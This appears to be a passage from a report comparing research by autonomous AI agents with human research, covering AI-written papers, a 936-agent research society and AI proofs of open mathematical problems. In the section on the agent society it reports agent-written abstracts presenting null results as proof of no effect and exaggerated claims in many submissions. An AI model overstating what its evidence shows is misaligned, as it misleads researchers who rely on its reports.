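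The closest attempt at Hassabis's test uses GPT-1900. Its developer, Michael Hla, trained it further on old physics texts, then used reinforcement learning to make it explain observations that nineteenth-century physics could not, such as the way light knocks electrons out of metal. The version described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later version did better. However, someone who already knew modern physics picked out the observations that mattered, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out which of their many unexplained results called for a new theory and which were errors.

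## Studies written by autonomous AI agents compared with human papers

AI research agents can now form a hypothesis, write the code, run the experiments and write a paper on the findings, so researchers can compare complete studies by AI and humans as well as proposals. Most of this work is in AI itself, where agents can run every experiment on a computer.

### The attempts behind one accepted paper

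The best-known research agent is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in 2024. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* that coding errors ruined five of the first version's twelve experiments. That version also labelled well-known techniques as novel, including training a model on small batches of examples.

A later version got a paper through peer review. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report that they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 submissions, but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

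The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If three ordinary papers each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, there would be a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one got in and a 22% chance that no more than one did. One acceptance out of three is therefore consistent both with papers as good as the average submission and with clearly worse ones.

The system also made many more than three attempts. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier account of the same trial, the system proposed about 40 ideas, and the team picked three, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript from each. The team wanted to see whether the system could produce one acceptable paper and did not try to measure how often it would.

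The accepted paper reported a negative result, which fit the workshop's focus on disappointing findings. The system had tried to improve how a neural network handles new combinations of familiar parts by penalising large changes between its successive internal representations, but this did not help. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing, so even the negative result is unreliable. They judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures, and say it is unclear how far AI can produce anything like a great conceptual leap.

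### Human involvement at Agents4Science

In October 2025 a group based mainly at Stanford held Agents4Science, a conference that required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Three language models reviewed all of them, human experts reviewed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. The human co-authors estimated AI's share of the work at each of four stages, from the hypothesis to the writing.

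AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the submissions but in only 14.9% of the accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve people more, but the evidence is thin. The 14.9% amounts to about seven papers. If the share had been the same as among submissions, there would have been eleven, and a difference of four could easily be chance. AI had done at least half the work at every stage in almost the same share of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

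It may be more informative that people were most involved in developing hypotheses and designing experiments, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. Several complained that the models lacked creativity, and one wrote that a model "struggled to generate novel or complex experimental ideas". But people may also keep the early stages because they enjoy them, and most of the models are now more than a year old.

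### A society of 936 agents

In a much larger experiment, from 19 August to 12 November 2026, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies with code and data. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues describe it in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint from many universities and alphaXiv, a platform for sharing and discussing papers. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), people chose the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit the papers. The laboratories reported how closely they followed these rules, but according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), nobody has fully verified their reports.

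About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. They posted their studies to a shared server, criticised one another in chat rooms and started their own journal. Negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis.

In the first comparison with human work, two Gemini models scored 202 agent studies and a matched set of human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. The average scores, out of 10, come from a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The differences between the agent and human averages come from Maier, so some are slightly different from what subtracting the averages gives, because of rounding.

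| | Agent studies | Human preprints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 | +2.01 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 | −0.39 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 | −0.30 |

On these figures, the agents' studies were much more rigorous than the human papers and only slightly less novel. However, the agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints in overall score. Replications should score well for rigour and poorly for novelty, so the first laboratory may have contributed to both gaps.

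The judges also read only the text. They gave the agents' studies 9.32 for matching claims to evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the results of closer checks. Of 552 agent-written abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented the failure to find an effect as proof that there was none. The agents' journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. A guest editor wrote programs to test 276 of the referees' criticisms on the studies' data. In 77 of the 156 tests of major criticisms, the study's main conclusion did not hold.

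Nobody ran the same checks on the human preprints, which might have done as badly. But the checks show that a language model can rate a paper as rigorous even when the paper is wrong. The novelty scores deserve at least as much caution, since a single sentence in the prompt can change how LLM judges rate novelty.

### Coding papers for new concepts

For the second comparison, Ahmad and colleagues counted what each paper introduced. They chose the agents' largest line of research, continual learning, which aims to let a model learn new tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones. They compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers on the same subject that major conferences on machine learning and language accepted in 2025 and 2026.

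A paper counted as introducing a new concept if it contributed a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting. The coding also separated papers that only renamed an existing concept from papers that introduced none. Suppose a study finds that a model gets worse at arithmetic after it learns French. If the study only reports the result, it introduces no concept. If it calls the effect "skill erosion" but measures ordinary forgetting, it renames an existing concept. If it defines a measure that predicts which skills any new task will damage, it introduces a new metric. The renaming category keeps invented terms, like those in the Stanford trial's AI proposals, from counting as new concepts.

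| | Agent studies | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new concept | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

These are Maier's figures. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) gives 89% for the conference papers. The two accounts may differ by only one paper, since 148 of 166 papers is 89% and 149 is 90%.

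In most of the agent studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves but did not propose a solution. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that other researchers could use.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI produces concepts as well as people do, because the other comparisons mostly rate ideas or whole papers. But the study counts concepts when someone proposes them, whether or not others adopt them, so a benchmark that nobody runs again counts as much as one that a whole field adopts. Maier also does not report who coded the papers, whether they knew which ones agents had written, or how often two coders agreed. These details matter because deciding whether a concept is new or just renamed takes judgment.

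The agents' citations give a rough indication of whether they reused one another's concepts. Chains of studies citing earlier studies were no deeper than random citation would produce, so there is little sign of reuse, though twelve weeks is a short time for it to happen.

### Could an unfair comparison explain the gap?

The conference papers had passed peer review, and the agent studies had not been through any comparable selection. Reviewers look for originality, so accepted papers should contain more new concepts than human research in general.

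ICLR's 2025 main conference accepted 32% of submissions, which gives a rough sense of how much this could matter. If the conferences in the comparison were equally selective and none of the papers they rejected introduced a new concept, the share of all submissions that introduced one would be 0.32 × 90%, or about 29%. Most of the gap would disappear under this extreme assumption, but people would still be ahead of the agents' 20%.

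A conference that accepted the same 32% of the agents' 125 studies would take 40. About 25 of the 125 introduced a new concept, so even if the conference accepted all of those, they would make up only about 63% of the accepted studies, well below 90%.

However, human researchers also abandon projects before submitting anything. If they had dropped half their projects and none of those contained a new concept, the 29% would fall to about 14%, below the agents' share. Both assumptions are unrealistic, because many rejected papers and abandoned projects contain new methods. Selection probably explains part of the gap, but nobody can say how much without records of every project a group of researchers started.

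Limited computing power is another possible explanation. Most of the agents' experiments used open models with at most 14 billion weights, which may have made it harder to beat the strongest existing method and so may help explain the 11%. Limited computing power explains the 20% less well, because defining a new metric or problem requires little computing.

The rules for credit may have had a larger effect. Researchers usually need a method that works to get a paper into a major conference, whereas these agents earned as much credit for showing that something did not work. Those rules made it reasonable to run a small diagnostic study and move on. The 20% therefore describes what the agents did when nobody required a new concept, and they might have done better if asked for one.

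Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to attribute to the rules. They often chose familiar topics and made small variations on existing tests. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader and explored less. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), an earlier experiment with a shared preprint server, agents progressed faster when they had access to one another's papers, but their goal was to raise accuracy on a fixed set of mathematics problems. Sharing may help agents reach a known target while making them less likely to look for a different one.

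### Promising ideas that agents abandon

*Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that when an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) partly separated these causes by giving agents the research questions from two unpublished human papers. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

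They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, which was not their main weakness. The agents started with hypotheses similar to the human researchers' but gave up the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

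A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. If agents in the larger experiment behaved like this too, they may have thought of some of the missing concepts but dropped them too early. The evidence comes from only two questions. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

Newer agents may do better. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1% of its agent's papers met the acceptance standard of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewer that accepted none of the competing agents' work. But Kirgis and colleagues found this reviewer the most lenient of those they used. It recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

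### Letting AI choose the question

In the AI Scientist trial, people narrowed the subject and picked which papers to submit. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, addressed both weaknesses by giving an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol only a broad area, applying new technology to social problems, and by reporting all five runs in the series.

The agent followed a written procedure. It listed at least six recent technologies, worked out what each had made possible, and looked for questions outside computing that people could not have answered before. It discarded questions whose answers followed from definitions or could not be checked against public data. Another model criticised the five best candidates, and the agent chose one, based mainly on its own scores for qualities such as impact and novelty.

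The five runs produced 77 candidate questions and five complete papers, with no research advice from people. A separate AI reviewer reran the analyses and reproduced the reported numbers. Two other models then scored the papers from 1 to 5. Their average scores were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the models rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. The reviewers placed the papers at or near workshop level and below main-conference level.

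The runs also resembled one another. All five listed the AlphaEarth satellite dataset among their technologies, and four built their studies on this kind of data. One tested whether such data could help match wetlands with similar water conditions, and found that it helped no more than scrambled data did. The agents did not see one another's work, so this looks like the sameness found in chatbots' product ideas, although the requirement to use public data had also narrowed the choice.

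During development, Fujimura found that small changes to the instructions coincided with large changes in subject. When the instructions specified computer science, the same model chose topics such as document retrieval. After Fujimura removed the mention of computer science and added a sentence suggesting problems in society, 14 of 15 candidate questions were about such problems. A person who supplies only a topic may therefore contribute a good deal to an agent's research, including at the 35 laboratories that chose topics for their agents.

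Fujimura counted the pilot run and cancelled the last run after seeing three results, and disclosed that both departed from the registered plan. More seriously, no human expert has assessed the papers, and the reviewers did not score any human papers for comparison.

Human reading time is also the obstacle to evaluating larger collections. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), groups of general-purpose agents received only a topic or a whole field and kept producing theoretical work in several subjects. The team released the output unedited, so readers can count the attempts. People haven't finished reviewing it, so nobody knows yet what share of the attempts produced anything new.

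## Open mathematical problems solved with AI

Anyone with the right training can check a proof step by step, so mathematicians can establish whether an AI system's result is correct without waiting for a panel's opinion or years of later research. Humans posed these problems, often decades ago, and since May 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic have solved some that leading mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. On those problems, AI has done better than any human researcher. It is harder to tell whether a proof contains a new concept that mathematicians can use elsewhere or only combines tools they already had.

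### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, because each inner point has four neighbours at distance 1 and every pair involves two points. Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the same grid. For example, a point far enough from the edges has twelve others at distance 5. Four are in its own row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1 and gives about 6n pairs. Some other distances give more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly as n increases.

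| Arrangement | Pairs at distance 1 |
|---|---|
| Points in a row | n − 1 |
| Square grid | about 2n |
| Erdős's shrunken grid (1946) | n^(1 + C/log log n), for a constant C |
| OpenAI's model (May 2026) | n^(1 + δ), with δ about 10⁻³⁸ |
| Will Sawin's improvement (2026) | about n^1.014 |
| Proven upper limit (1984) | about n^1.333 |

In Erdős's arrangement the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that this happens in every arrangement. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, puts that amount at about 10⁻³⁸. Erdős's grid still gives more pairs for any number of points that anyone could draw. Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon raised the amount to 0.014, which means that doubling the number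 of points multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.02.

The method came from algebraic number theory. The square of a distance in the grid is a² + b², where a and b are whole numbers. This factors as (a + bi)(a − bi), where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of the form a + bi are called Gaussian integers, and how the squared distance factors into them determines how many grid points lie at that distance from a given point. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have more symmetries, and used existing theory, including work by Golod and Shafarevich, to show that suitable systems exist (OpenAI, 2026).

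Sawin identified the step that people had missed, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. The model took pieces of a fixed size from richer and richer number systems. The natural generalisation is to take bigger and bigger pieces of one larger number system, but this only reproduces Erdős's count. Nearly everything else in the proof was familiar to number theorists, so the proof mainly combined known tools, with one new way of using them.

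Four mathematicians, including Sawin and Thomas Bloom, soon used techniques related to the model's to refute another conjecture. The conjecture says that any finite set of numbers must produce many different sums or many different products when its members are paired in every possible way. The set {1, 2, 3, 4}, for instance, gives only seven different sums but nine products. The mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture allows. People did almost all of this work, but Aaronson says the model's proof directly inspired it. Because the model's technique proved reusable, it is a concept by the definition used here, though a modest one built from human ideas.

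Bloom thinks a person could have found the original proof if they had spent serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, wanted to extend his grid to other number systems, and known a specialised part of number theory. Few geometers had that knowledge. Aaronson therefore wonders whether the model found something within people's reach that they had overlooked for accidental reasons, though he limits this to AI "right now". This explanation makes the model's success less mysterious, but the proof is still new. It also fits the wide-ranging combination of ideas that Patel had expected from models in 2023.

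### New answers with little new theory

Two results from the summer gave mathematicians fewer new tools. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. One such map turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). It changes the shape of a region but not its area, and subtracting x² from the second number reverses it. The conjecture says that any polynomial map that scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere is reversible. Claude found a map in three variables that meets this condition but sends different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed.

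According to Alberto (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to have found the example, and he worked out an explanation of it with help from another model. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) points out that experts care mostly about the two-variable case, which the example leaves open. The example is a remarkable new object, but nobody has reported a general method coming out of it.

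In August, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. One concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. Computing the permanent of a large table appears to be extremely slow, but nobody had proved that it takes more than about n² arithmetic steps for an n × n table. The model proved that it takes at least on the order of n² log log n steps.

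In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson was excited about the result, but two readers objected that the proof only applies techniques specialists had used for decades. One said anybody in the field would have tried the main technique first and probably reached a similar bound. Aaronson asked why, in that case, the bound for such a famous problem had stayed at n² for so long. Both sides may be right, because people can fail to try a known technique on a problem for decades, and applying it then produces a new result without a new concept.

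### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an unreleased model produced most of them from a single prompt each, using an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. The manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002.

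A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of colours, such as ten. Each rule links two variables, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by picking a colour for one variable, following the rules to the rest, and trying another colour if that fails. But if 1% of the rules have to be broken, following a single bad rule can give the wrong colour to every variable after it. The unique games conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold from puzzles in which at most 1% can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that seem to have no fast method.

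The conjecture matters because researchers had already proved many results that depend on it. One concerns the problem of dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Khot and others showed that, if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to guarantee even 88%. The October proof made this result and many similar ones unconditional.

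Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, said that the model's proof uses a completely new construction, according to her husband Aaronson's October post *The Mathocalypse*. In this field, a construction is usually a way of turning one problem into another, so that a fast method for the second would also solve the first. Researchers regularly adapt one another's constructions, which makes this one of the strongest candidates for a concept produced by AI. Moshkovitz is unusually well placed to recognise that it is new because she knows the approaches that failed. But hers was an early reaction, and it will take longer to see whether the construction works for other problems.

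### Three results about the Riemann zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the way prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and its extension to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The places where the function equals zero determine how far the count of primes strays from a smooth estimate. Riemann's hypothesis was that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly ½, which puts them on one vertical line.

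An unreleased version of Claude made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to try to resolve the full hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half while he sent mostly encouragement.

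Claude's proof joins two lines of human work. One group of mathematicians had recently freed a method from 1973 of its assumption that the hypothesis is true, and Enrico Bombieri had published a relevant paper in 2000. Claude placed the zeros in a single algebraic expression, in which those on the line contribute positively and those off it negatively. It then used totals that number theorists know how to compute to limit how many could be off the line. The principle resembles a simple fact about lists of numbers. If the total is positive, the number of positive entries is at least

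(sum of the entries)² / (sum of their squares)

For the list 2, 2, 1, −1, the square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares is 16/10, so at least two entries must be positive. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require checking the sign of each entry. Anthropic's mathematicians credit Claude with the "courage" to treat all the zeros together. They regard the remaining calculations as unsurprising.

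OpenAI's October release contained a stronger kind of result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Until then, the region that mathematicians knew to be free of zeros narrowed with height. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 at any height. If no zero has a real part above θ, the estimated number of primes up to x is off by at most about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors. There are roughly 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes up to 10⁸⁰. The October result limits the error in that estimate to about 10⁷⁰, and the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁴⁰.

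The number theorist Alex Kontorovich thought a person who had produced the quasi-Riemann proof would instantly have won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. But experts who examined the proof found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it uses things people "had toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. By his reading, the proof was an extraordinary combination of existing ideas and probably not a new theory.

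On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a generalised version covering a wider family of functions. He published 17 million lines of code and a short note. Claude had also explained the proof in words, but Alpöge chose not to release the explanation, which ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since at least his graduation in 2014, and his note describes months of joint work with dated steps. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), one of Claude's contributions was to suggest the length of a chain of theta lifts, which are ways of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge admitted that he had a limited command of some of the mathematics in the proof, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He therefore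 directed the project but didn't contribute everything in it, and outsiders can't tell from his note which ideas were his and which were Claude's.

Keating's first impression was that this proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann one. If so, it is not a simple extension of the October result, but its methods could still be old. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques. According to Understanding AI, Tao had told Patel in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Even if he was right, the proof could be a combination of existing areas rather than a new type of mathematics. As of early December, no expert appears to have published an account of the proof's main ideas.

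### What Lean certifies

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The kernel could have bugs, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, which are unlikely to share the same mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker within a day and declared "full confidence" in it.

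This lets people be certain of a proof that nobody has read. They only have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, which are short, and trust the kernel. The kernel will not accept a false statement, however badly written the remaining millions of lines are. But it checks one step at a time, and mathematicians who want to understand a proof need to know why it takes those steps, which of them are essential to the argument, and which would work on another problem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but did not know what it was.

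The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about a difficult theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, so in 2020 he challenged others to check it in Lean. In *Lean*, de Moura recalls that the team confirmed and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze could explain the ideas to anyone who asked, but much of the Riemann proof may not yet have anyone who can explain it.

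Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number or 2. Lean would certify a proof of the resulting statement, which is trivial. In September, critics questioned whether the formal version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations matched the informal one. These equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof showed that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time if an outside force acts on it.

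The kernel also provides no information about novelty. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) notes that the kernel cannot establish whether two teams have found the same proof, or how much of an AI proof was already in the hints and sketches people supplied. The paper therefore looks for ways to measure the distance between proofs.

Many AI proofs lack even this formal certification. About 42% of the main October results had a formal version soon after release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a checking program he helped develop, found a substantial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held.

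### Turning an AI proof into a method

Mathematicians sometimes find more in an AI proof than the AI system did. Liu gives an example from the study of matroids, abstract structures that capture what it means for a collection of objects, such as directions in space, to be independent. Each matroid has a polynomial associated with it, and mathematicians had made two conjectures about these polynomials:

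- All the roots of the polynomial are real numbers.
- Its coefficients are log-concave, meaning that the square of each is at least the product of its two neighbours, as in 1, 4, 5, 2.

The first property implies the second for polynomials of this kind. The second implies that the coefficients are unimodal, meaning they never rise again once they have begun to fall.

Liu and a collaborator gave Rethlas, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, only the definition and the first conjecture. In just under five hours, the agent disproved the conjecture by finding a matroid whose polynomial has some non-real roots, and it stopped there. The two mathematicians turned the agent's construction into a general method and interpreted it geometrically. They used the method to build a matroid whose polynomial has coefficients that are not even unimodal, which refutes both conjectures.

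Here the AI system produced the construction, but people supplied the concept. The agent did what its prompt asked, and the prompt did not mention the second conjecture or ask for a general method. The agent did not generalise its construction unprompted. Liu takes this case as a sign that understanding still needs human experts, but a second run that asked the agent to generalise would have shown whether it could.

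The length of the Riemann proof makes the same kind of work much harder, though perhaps less so than it first seemed. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has compressed the 17 million lines to about 76,000, less than 0.5% of the original. That is still very long, but a group of specialists could study it. If the essential argument is that short, most of the original was routine or redundant, and any new ideas should be easier to find.

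People have already begun to build on the October results, and *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several examples in Lean. One mathematician used the absence of zeros above 7/8 to prove facts about class numbers, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in certain number systems. This reuses a result rather than a concept, because it doesn't require understanding why the zeros are absent. Others refined the argument behind the 7/8, or extended OpenAI's faster method of matrix multiplication from complex numbers to other number systems. Those projects drew on the proofs themselves, so they come closer to reusing a concept. They appeared within two months, whereas the agents in the society of 936 showed little sign of building on one another's concepts in twelve weeks.

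### Theories, definitions and conjectures

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said after the August results that Astra was not "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Mathematicians call the creation of new branches "theory building". A theory supplies definitions and general statements that make many problems easier, and its creator may have had no particular problem in mind. Buzzard and others value this work at least as highly as proofs.

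In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Scholze had made a similar point in June. *End of Civilization News* quotes him as saying that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics". On this view, the Riemann proof has solved a problem but has not yet produced the understanding that mathematicians seek.

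The medallists' argument is about what mathematics is for. It leaves open whether an AI proof contains new concepts, since Alpöge's code could contain a brilliant idea that no one has understood yet. AI proofs can also improve understanding. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when asked, in effect, whether the unit distance proof had done so, because it showed that number theory has much more to contribute to such geometric problems than people had suspected. The number theorist Arul Shankar went further, saying the proof demonstrates that models can have original, ingenious ideas.

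A few later cases come closer to what Brown said was missing. The mathematicians Shelley and Bosch were working on similar bounds for two different problems, one about networks of straightest-possible paths whose pulls balance at every junction and the other about point particles that bounce off one another. Bosch suggested that both might belong to a common framework and gave this idea to Pharos, a team of agents based on GPT-6 Astra. Within an hour, Pharos wrote a definition in the language of mechanics that covers both problems, then used the framework to improve the bounds. The mathematicians named the new objects "collision systems" and spent several days simplifying the proof.

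This definition was made by AI and covers more than one case, so it meets part of the test for a concept. But Bosch suggested that such a definition might exist, which may have been the more creative half of the work. Claude Fable 5.1, working alone, failed to find a common framework. Liu, who reports all this, also helped develop Pharos. No one outside the project is known to have used collision systems yet.

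A proof from November contains a different kind of candidate, a new inequality. In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on problems without special structure, if speed is measured by how many times a computer has to look at its input. A system from Physical Superintelligence, built around an Anthropic model, found a proof on its third day. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), the proof relies on earlier work by three mathematicians, but its key step is the new inequality, which the system obtained by pairing up strings of zeros and ones. Mathematicians often reuse inequalities, so this one may matter beyond the conjecture.

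Good AI conjectures remain rarer in the published cases, though the paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez contains one. This is partly because of what people ask for. In its October prompts, OpenAI told the model to resolve a given problem and present a full solution, which gave it no reason to propose a new branch of mathematics. Brown's remark fairly described what Astra had done by August, but no one has published a comparable effort in which researchers used thousands of prompts to ask for definitions or conjectures.

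Some of Aaronson's readers argued in May that AI was only solving isolated puzzles and had not begun to build theories. Aaronson expected them to find new reasons for indifference once AI solved harder problems. AI has since solved harder problems, including some in fields with a great deal of theory. The readers' objection that AI has not built such a theory itself still stands, because collision systems are far from a new branch of mathematics.

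### Missing attempts, chosen problems and shared credit

Announcements of solved problems seldom include the number of failures. OpenAI said that each of its ten August solutions cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) observed that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving. Brown confirmed that OpenAI had tried other major problems and failed.

Some projects do report how many problems they attempted. In May, a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). OpenAI said it had given its model about 4,000 problems for the October release. Dividing the 372 families of results by 4,000 gives 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because one family can answer several questions. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant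 enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

A single success can also take many attempts. While finding a new proof of a known theorem in algebraic geometry, Pharos established 273 intermediate facts, but the final proof needed only four of them. Human mathematicians rarely keep comparable records.

People choose which problems to give AI, and they favour the kinds that models do well. Erdős problems are mostly in number theory and combinatorics, where models have been strong, and each has a definite answer. Bloom collected them on a website from 2023 onwards and worked out what Erdős had meant where the wording was unclear. Despite this care, the list marked some solved problems as open. On Christmas Day 2025, two amateurs announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI, but within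 hours another user found that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977.

The same two amateurs noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was. Sumner's encouragement and OpenAI's instruction to ignore a problem's open status had a similar purpose. These small human contributions had no mathematical content, but some of the results might not exist without them.

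Mathematical contributions are harder to trace. After the August release, researchers said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. In September, hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about his progress with Alpöge on a rival project. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces that project to a programme begun by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger result, for fluids with no outside force, also with a great deal of help from AI. Crediting any of these proofs to AI alone or to a human alone would leave out many of the contributions behind it.

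Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis and had shown it to colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. He then released a 900-page draft that still had gaps, and mathematicians are working through it. If they can complete it, the two proofs would allow an unusually direct comparison of the concepts that a person and an AI system used to prove the same theorem.

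## AI hypotheses tested in the laboratory

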